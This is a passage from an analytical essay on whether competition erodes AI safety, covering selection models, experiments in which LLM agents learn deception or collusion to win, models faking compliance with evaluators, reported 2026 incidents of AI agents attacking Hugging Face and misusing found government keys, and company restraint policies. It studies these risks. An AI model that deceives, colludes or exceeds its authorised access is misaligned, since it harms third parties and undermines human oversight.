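Even if power-maximising agents won, the world they made might not be worthless. Carlsmith points out that they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be extremely intelligent and keep learning. They might be conscious, if consciousness comes with any mind that can reflect on itself and model the world. They might also be varied, because there may be no single ranking of agents by competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Strategies could therefore keep changing without one design ever taking over.

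Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, beauty and love. Missiles work well without being very beautiful, and agents that cooperate because it benefits them have no reason to be kind to the weak. If selection for power is strong, qualities that used to accompany power may no longer do so. Harris finds something similar in the model of self-designing AI. If benefit to humans is only correlated with fitness and cannot fall below some minimum, it settles at the level that accompanies maximum fitness. Without that minimum, catastrophes can occur even after fitness has reached its maximum.

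Carlsmith concludes that such a future might be acceptable, perhaps something like nature today, though it would still include war. But unrestrained competition could plausibly be so bad that people should not simply let it happen. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least involving power-maximising agents, even though restraint risks tyranny and stagnation. There is some hope for good values even if the strategy-stealing assumption fails against some imaginable rivals, because the agents that would beat good ones may never exist.

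Hanson questions whether changed values are a loss. Competition has shaped life on Earth for about four billion years, and animals with brains for at least half a billion, and Hanson judges that those animals have on average had lives worth living. Their values changed as their worlds changed, and human values will too. Hanson would not think it terrible if, for example, people's descendants communicated mostly by text and lost interest in music. Hanson has preferences about what descendants value, but does not consider those preferences threatened enough to justify handing the world to a single AI ruler, which might decay, destroy itself or prevent expansion. That gamble might make sense only if every alternative were almost certain to be nearly worthless.

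Hanson also predicts that, under continued competition, descendants will come to value reproduction directly and abstractly. That is close to Carlsmith's power-maximising agent, so Hanson and Carlsmith disagree more about how bad the outcome would be than about what competition will produce. Hanson's historical evidence is limited to creatures with brains, so it can't settle whether competition would preserve conscious experience in machines that might do the same work without it, the possibility that worried Bostrom.

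### When erosion occurs, stalls or reverses

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when selection would favour AI systems that help people. In their model, a system can put all its resources into copying itself or use some of them to help humans. If everyone shares the benefit equally, helpful systems lose, because they have fewer resources left for copying themselves and their rivals gain just as much from the help.

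Failures change this. In each cycle of training and deployment there is a probability p of a shock, such as a fault in software that many copies share. People then restore some of the damaged systems. They restore a helpful one with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. If people offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

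where h is the systems' ability to restore themselves divided by people's ability to restore them. The formula applies when s is above one half, and the share stays between 0 and 1.

With p at 2% and c at 10%, selection favours helpful behaviour 20% of the time if people never restore the wrong systems and the systems can't restore themselves. The figure drops to zero if s is below about 86%, or if the systems can do about a fifth as much restoration as people can. Regular rewards work better. If s is 90%, a bonus worth 12.5% of a system's normal growth is enough to make fully helpful behaviour the winning strategy.

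People may fail to keep this up, since telling helpful systems from selfish ones takes effort and everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. Penalties can also backfire. In one example, real compliance reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking it reduces growth by 15%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Real compliance then yields the most growth only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Open selfishness yields more if the penalty is smaller, and faking yields more if it is larger, because honest systems are sometimes penalized by mistake.

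Erosion can be fast or slow. If people stop favouring helpful systems and helping sets a system back 5% per cycle relative to selfish ones, fully helpful systems shrink to about 8% of their original relative size after 50 cycles. In simulations where people went on favouring helpful systems to some extent, behaviour took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to approach its long-run level. Chance also affects the outcome. Among 1,000 simulated histories that differed only in when shocks came, human numbers entered lasting growth within ten generations in 52%. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, because nobody can yet make good estimates of the quantities involved.

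| Outcome | Condition | Source of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion occurs | Good conduct is costly and rivals share its benefits equally | Lo and Zhao |
| Erosion occurs | AI systems can recover from failures without people, and people offer no other reward for good conduct | Lo and Zhao |
| Erosion occurs | Deceiving evaluators earns a system more computing power | Harris |
| Erosion stalls | Agents can postpone what they value at little cost, and their successors still value it | Shulman |
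| Erosion stalls | Careful actors still hold a large share when unclaimed resources run out, and defence is cheap | Commenters on Carlsmith |
| Erosion reverses | People identify good conduct accurately and reward it by more than it costs | Lo and Zhao |
| Erosion reverses | Agents of similar power deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated | Millidge |

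## What experiments on people and AI agents show

Nobody has good estimates of the quantities that determine whether values erode, but researchers can put people or AI agents into small competitions and record what they do. These experiments are mostly evidence about the first step of the argument, that competition selects against safety and humane values.

### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited paid participants through the research website Prolific, paired them, and told each person to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth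 £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only winners, including players who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong at every level of risk. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one chose Unsafe just once, that player would win outright and could expect about 99 units even under the 90% maximum. But if both always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 7 units under the 90% maximum and 27 under the 60% maximum. Under the 10% maximum, each could expect about 61, slightly more than by always choosing Safe.

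The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They had expected people to play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum, but after the first round both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They had also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing the early results, and it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the others.

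The findings about rivalry are exploratory because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their planned tests had failed. Among 338 participants, the odds of an Unsafe choice roughly doubled when the opponent had just made one. Under the type of statistical model they had planned to use, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the increase was only about a third and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.057).

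The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%. This result is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant without first-round choices. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed slightly.

Fernández Domingos and Han also never varied the competition. Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less safe. It does suggest that people respond to a rival's conduct, which could increase safety or reduce it. In the accompanying model, the best strategy under the 90% maximum is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move, so two players who both follow it always choose Safe.

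### Competition and moral behaviour

To find out whether competition changes conduct, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't compete. In a well-known experiment by Falk and Szech, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave mixed results. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested whether the choice of design was the reason. They asked research teams around the world to devise online experiments on the same question, each with a competitive and a non-competitive version. They ran 45 of these designs at the same time, randomly assigning 18,123 people to them.

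In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for pay. In the competitive version, they received a bonus if they reported more correct answers than a stranger. The measure of immorality was how much people exaggerated their scores. In another design, people moved sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. Some competed for a £10 prize for the fastest in a group of 25, and others did the task without a prize.

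Competition made moral behaviour slightly worse on average, with a pooled effect of about −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results varied between designs more than chance would explain. Four designs showed a clear harmful effect and one a clear beneficial effect, by the strict standard that Huber and colleagues had set in advance. They estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A single experiment of this kind, including the mouse experiment and the AI race,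 is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

Some of the average effect may also be an artefact. In four designs, people dropped out of the competitive and non-competitive versions at different rates, and excluding those designs shrinks the estimate to about −0.066. The half of the designs that other teams had rated highest showed no reliable effect when analysed separately. All the participants were online, and those who competed faced strangers for small prizes or, in ten designs, for no money.

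### Training AI systems to win

Developers can retrain competing AI agents on whatever succeeded, which nobody can do with people. El and Zou (2025) tried this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama, in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to Scott Alexander's essay. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 customers simulated by another language model commented on the pitches and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou did the same with election statements and social media posts.

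Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on new material, while another language model checked the messages for falsehoods and other harmful content. The results with text feedback were as follows.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
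| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou's headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media is a relative increase, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Deception and success did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches contained more falsehoods but won hardly any more contests, while Llama's social media posts became both more successful and more accurate.

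The result also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and education instead of by a short biography. On average, misleading sales claims still increased by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Because the comparison was with models that had not been retrained, some of the changes may come from retraining itself rather than from training to win.

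The persuasive gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This doesn't show that the false claims caused the preference. Real customers can also discover that a product isn't what the seller promised, and El and Zou acknowledge that they might punish invented claims that simulated customers let pass.

Agents can also learn from a contest without being retrained. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six larger models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, then reviewed what had happened and rewrote their own instructions. Nobody told them to lie or to be honest. GPT-5's share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. Both shares also rose for the other five models.

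Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals with a different strategy can't displace once it is common. Their experiment doesn't test that, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no strategy spread through a population. The agents were also deceptive from the start, telling at least one falsehood in 84% or more of their bidding sessions. When Ying and colleagues steered the revision towards honesty, deception became less frequent and some agents still did very well, with Gemini winning every contract. But the honesty-guided strategies transferred less well to new scenarios, where Qwen won 67% of contracts with an honesty-guided strategy and all of them with a deceptive one.

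### Selection in populations of agents

Selection can change a population without any agent learning anything. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) isolated this process with populations of 20 agents that answered multiplication and subtraction problems for pay. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one with a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt replaced it. The agents didn't know the payment rule and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not scheme.

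One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market did not fine wrong answers but charged one unit for every token (roughly a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts in that market told agents to show no working, and one began "You are a silent calculator".

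The second market rewarded wrong answers as much as right ones, so it didn't directly favor mistakes. Accuracy fell because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which they replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose to 67%, though with only ten runs this could be chance. Rewriting the prompts therefore doesn't explain the collapse, and if anything it raised accuracy.

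This is the clearest evidence so far that market selection can remove a quality buyers want, and that it can strengthen that quality if someone checks for it and penalizes its absence. Most real buyers care about both cost and accuracy, but Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market that rewarded both.

Cooperation has spread in some populations of AI agents. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents could give resources to one another, and the most successful half of each generation survived to advise the next. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no comparison group without selection, so these results might have come from the way each model rewrites strategies rather than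 from selection.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar split among newer models. Its agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. More successful strategies were copied more often. With one style of prompt, populations based on GPT-5.4 Mini ended up cooperative 70% of the time. Those based on Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up aggressive in as many as 77% of the runs that began with an unbalanced mix of strategies. The model's developer predicted the outcome better than any other factor examined. The traits developers give their models may therefore matter as much as the competition the models later face.

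Repeated dealings, one of Beren Millidge's conditions for competition to favour kindness, don't seem to be enough alone. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates trades in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a garage does with a car repair. When the same agents traded over several rounds, prices fell and more buyers took part, but sellers often cheated them. The buyers focused mainly on price and didn't punish fraud enough to stop it. Even so, these markets were generally more efficient than comparable ones with human participants.

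*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put AI sellers under three kinds of financial pressure: a price war, higher platform fees and heavy debts. When buyers could rely only on sellers' reputations, deception was about equally common under all three. This suggests competition may corrupt conduct by causing financial strain, in which case other causes of strain would do the same. Adding warrants, which back sellers' claims with a guarantee, made the markets work better under all three pressures, though the guarantees were weakest when profit margins were thin.

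Cooperation among competitors can also harm everyone else. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier research, that AI agents that meet repeatedly in an auction can end up colluding without any explicit agreement.

### From small markets to firms and states

The experiment most closely resembles real firms in the price of computing. Companies that use AI usually pay for tokens, and in many kinds of work they can't easily check the answers. Where both are true, the pressure that ruined accuracy in the simulated market also exists in real ones. But real companies can read complaints, test products and change suppliers before they go bankrupt, which nobody in the experiment did. Researchers still disagree about how much selection already acts on AI. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argued in 2026 that evolvable AI is "domesticated, not feral" and not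 yet a Darwinian threat, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied that the danger is too serious to leave to intuition.

Many specialists expect racing to cause harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. Those who rated competitive dynamics put the chance of a catastrophe from them by 2030 at 16.6% on average, or about 7% if governments and organisations took practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues present these figures as a summary of the panel's beliefs, not as measured frequencies, so the survey does not add to the experimental evidence.

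The evidence applies least well to states. None of these experiments involved governments, and states seldom go bankrupt and get replaced by altered copies of their rivals. A government might match a rival's unsafe move, as some players did in the AI race game, but officials who answer to a legislature and have intelligence about the other side are in a very different position from strangers playing for £2.

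Long-run selection depends most on the difference in growth rates between careful and careless competitors, which the human experiments don't measure. Huber and colleagues measured how people behaved, but not whether those who behaved worse went on to gain resources and imitators. In the simulated market, Pilgrim and colleagues set the rewards themselves, so the speed of the collapse is weak evidence of how fast a real industry would change.

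None of the experiments tested whether the loss was hard to reverse, the second step of the argument, either. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, so most of the original variety had gone. But random rewriting kept producing new prompts, and accuracy would probably have recovered if Pilgrim and colleagues had started fining agents for mistakes. They could have done that at any time because they controlled the payment rule, but there may be nobody who can change the incentives of competing firms and states in the same way.

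## Whether voluntary restraint lasts among AI companies

The third step of the argument is that only durable enforcement can stop competition from eroding safety. But companies might restrain themselves without enforcement if each expects its rivals to do the same, or if customers and staff reward restraint. A simple game shows when restraint that depends on rivals can last. The conduct of the leading AI companies in 2026 gives some evidence about both kinds of restraint.

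### How expected repeal affects conduct now

Suppose two companies have agreed to develop AI slowly, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier game about equal power. Each company gets 3 points a year while both keep the agreement. A company that breaks it alone gets 5 points that year, and both get 1 point in every year after.

Whether a company gains by keeping the agreement depends on two numbers. The discount factor, δ, is the value a company puts on a point next year compared with a point now. The survival chance, q, is the probability that an agreement nobody has broken will still be in force a year later. If the agreement ends, for example because a government repeals it or a new chief executive withdraws, both companies then earn 1 point a year.

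Compared with having no agreement, a company that breaks it gains 4 points once. A company that keeps it gains 2 points this year, 2δq next year, 2(δq)² the year after, and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δq). Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as breaking it if

δq ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint lasts if the agreement's survival chance is 0.6 (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54), but not if it is 0.5 (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45). The payoffs are the same in both cases, but at 0.5 the companies break the agreement now because they expect it to end soon. Companies can break a law for the same reason if everyone expects the next government to repeal it, unless the penalties outweigh the gain from breaking it.

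This condition requires less than the word "durable" suggests. At that discount factor, a survival chance of about 56% a year is enough, and most ordinary laws surely exceed that. The agreement doesn't have to be a law. However, meeting the condition only makes restraint possible, because both companies will still cheat if each expects the other to.

Restraint is harder to sustain when cheating is difficult to detect. If a company could cheat for two years before its rival noticed, δq would have to be at least 0.71, which means a survival chance of about 79%. Restraint is also harder to sustain when the prize for cheating is bigger. If breaking the agreement alone earned 9 points instead of 5, the survival chance would have to be about 83%. A company might well expect a prize that large if it thought AI would soon speed up AI research and turn a short lead into a long one.

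### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was the best-known promise by an AI company to restrain itself. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models above certain capability levels until it had suitable safeguards, and to pause if necessary. In February 2026 it dropped that general promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

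Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. The promise had lasted less than three years, and Anthropic dropped it before having to choose between a long pause and its competitive position.

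OpenAI's policy also depends on what its rivals do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. But it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, reasoning that the world would then be more dangerous whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival.

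If every careful company had a clause like this, none could use it to undercut another careful company. But a single careless rival could allow them all to lower their standards part of the way towards the rival's.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of Astra, an upcoming model, because it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its framework required the slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI also introduced stricter security controls for work on its more capable models. No law required either step. But OpenAI applies the framework to itself, and its leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework.

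### The autumn of 2026

By then OpenAI had already paused training once for another reason. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a large group of agents in the Hugging Face attack had pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

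Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He did not propose to stop training, and set out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
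2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step would be legally difficult and need government support.

The heads of rival AI companies endorsed the essay within hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of these posts named a limit or a date. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. According to Kanchwala's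 *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he later backed independent auditors and shared standards but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they had only wanted rules that suited them.

After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in late September, President Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers but rejected a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there.

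OpenAI paused again in the same week. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys and used them to access data, but only public data. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

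On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Musk, Amodei and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed, along with the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

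- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

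None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

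Outside audits could make cheating easier to detect, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so a rival might never hear what they found. There is also reason to doubt internal checks. Basu cites a *New York Times* report, published the day the companies signed, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

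Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft, and was not responding to any incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable.

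The same day, Altman and Brockman published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They also defended competition, arguing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

### Whether safety can pay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei (2026) also argues that competition can improve safety through a "race to the top". A company that works carefully can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, attract people who want to work that way, and give the public better information about the risks. This puts pressure on its rivals to match it.

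Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Losing staff and customers could make breaking the agreement less rewarding, so restraint would depend less on the agreement itself. Suppose these losses lower the reward for being the only company to break the agreement from 5 points to 4. The threshold for δq, the discount factor times the survival chance, then falls from 0.5 to a third. At a discount factor of 0.9, a survival chance of about 37% is enough. If the reward fell below 3, no company would want to break the agreement.

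Amodei admits that although a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, a safety-minded leader also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by leading, Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks Anthropic's own standards are badly inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise standards from second place. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice merely to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

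An older and simpler objection to the idea that competition erodes safety is that customers often pay for safety. Airlines lose passengers if people think their planes might crash, and carmakers advertise their results in crash tests. Businesses likewise have good reason to avoid an AI agent that deletes their files or leaks their data.

The objection is sound where buyers bear the harm and can tell a safe product from a dangerous one, as in the simulated market that fined wrong answers. It's much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the task they were working on. Even a customer who understood the danger perfectly would have little reason to pay the full cost of preventing a catastrophe that threatened everyone, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

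### How much the companies slowed down

Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's six-week delay could be a large part of a lead. But the company continued its smaller-scale research, which he acknowledged would recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

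The effect on AI progress was probably far smaller than six weeks. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave median estimates from an AI Futures Project model. The estimates have wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low.

| Measure | Status | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Under way at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
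| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | Anthropic's experiment; the estimate assumes it continues throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait | Amodei's proposal for a law; the estimate assumes it starts in January 2027 and covers every model improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

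One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the time for later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public.

These events count against the strict version of the third premise, that competition makes restraint impossible. Two of the leading companies slowed down although no law required it, and Anthropic did so without an incident that forced it to. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's own systems had misbehaved and carrying on could have damaged the company.

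The companies also acted under some threat of enforcement. Berkowitz reported that members of Congress were pressing for action on AI in September, that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause, and that restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. If companies slowed down partly for that reason, their conduct can't show what they would do without the prospect of a law.

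The companies also asked for rules that would bind their rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, and lets the government block training or deployment that poses an unacceptable risk. The effect of competition is clearest in the waiting period, since Anthropic accepted 14 days alone but proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone. This fits Gan's finding that laboratories acting together would accept much more delay for the same gain in safety than a laboratory that is racing. It also fits a plan to burden competitors, as Sacks suspected, though a company with only that aim would have had little reason to delay its own model first.

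The record so far covers a few months, and the delays in it lasted weeks. It therefore supports a weaker premise than the original: companies will restrain themselves when the sacrifice is modest, but probably won't accept a long delay unless they expect their rivals to be bound too. How much this matters depends on how long a delay safety requires. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

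Even a durable American law might not be enough to sustain a long slowdown. Amodei warned in September that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A longer delay would need China's agreement or some way of slowing its developers.

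## How a binding rule could keep more choices open

The fourth step of the argument is that a rule, although it takes choices away, can be narrow enough to leave open more futures than it closes. This relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open. Economists developed this idea for forests and wild land before philosophers applied it to humanity's future.

### Option value in economics

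Suppose a government must decide whether to clear a forest for farming. Once cleared, the forest will never grow back. Farmland would be worth 60 in each of two periods. The standing forest is worth 40 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 140 if researchers find a valuable plant there and nothing if they don't, with a 50% chance of each.

If the government has to decide now, once and for all, it should clear the forest, because farming is worth 120 and preservation has an expected value of only 110. But if it can wait, it can keep the forest for one period, find out whether the plant is there, and clear the land only if it isn't. Waiting is worth 40 now plus an even chance of 140 or 60 later, for an expected total of 140. Being able to wait therefore raises the value of the best decision by 20.

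This gain disappears if the government learns nothing in the meantime, because waiting is then worth no more than 110. It also disappears if the government can restore a cleared forest, including the plant, because it could farm the land now and still change its mind later.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, introduced this way of thinking. Henry's example was a plan for a ring road through the forests around Paris. A planner who replaces each uncertain future value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Environmental economists usually call the gain from waiting "quasi-option value" because they already used "option value" for something that arises only when people are averse to risk, as the OECD's *Quasi-option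 value* explains.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, put partly hypothetical numbers on the discovery of a wild relative of corn in the Mexican mountains. They set the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at under $0.8 billion. But a planner who waits can still develop the land later. They calculated an option value of $328 million, so the planner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of doing so exceed those of preservation by more than that.

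Their model assumes that what people learn doesn't depend on whether they develop the land. Botanists, for example, can study a wild plant without ploughing up its habitat. This assumption often fails for AI, which is why Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023. A rule that stops development can also stop some of the learning that was meant to be the reason for waiting.

### Humanity's choices

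In longtermist ethics, which gives great weight to the effects of present actions on the distant future, humanity makes the choice, and much of what it learns is moral. Economists had already considered a similar problem. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) values natural assets on the assumption that nobody knows what future people will prefer, and finds that this uncertainty can be a powerful reason to conserve them. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2013 that there is "great option value" in preserving people's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* quotes this passage and disputes it.

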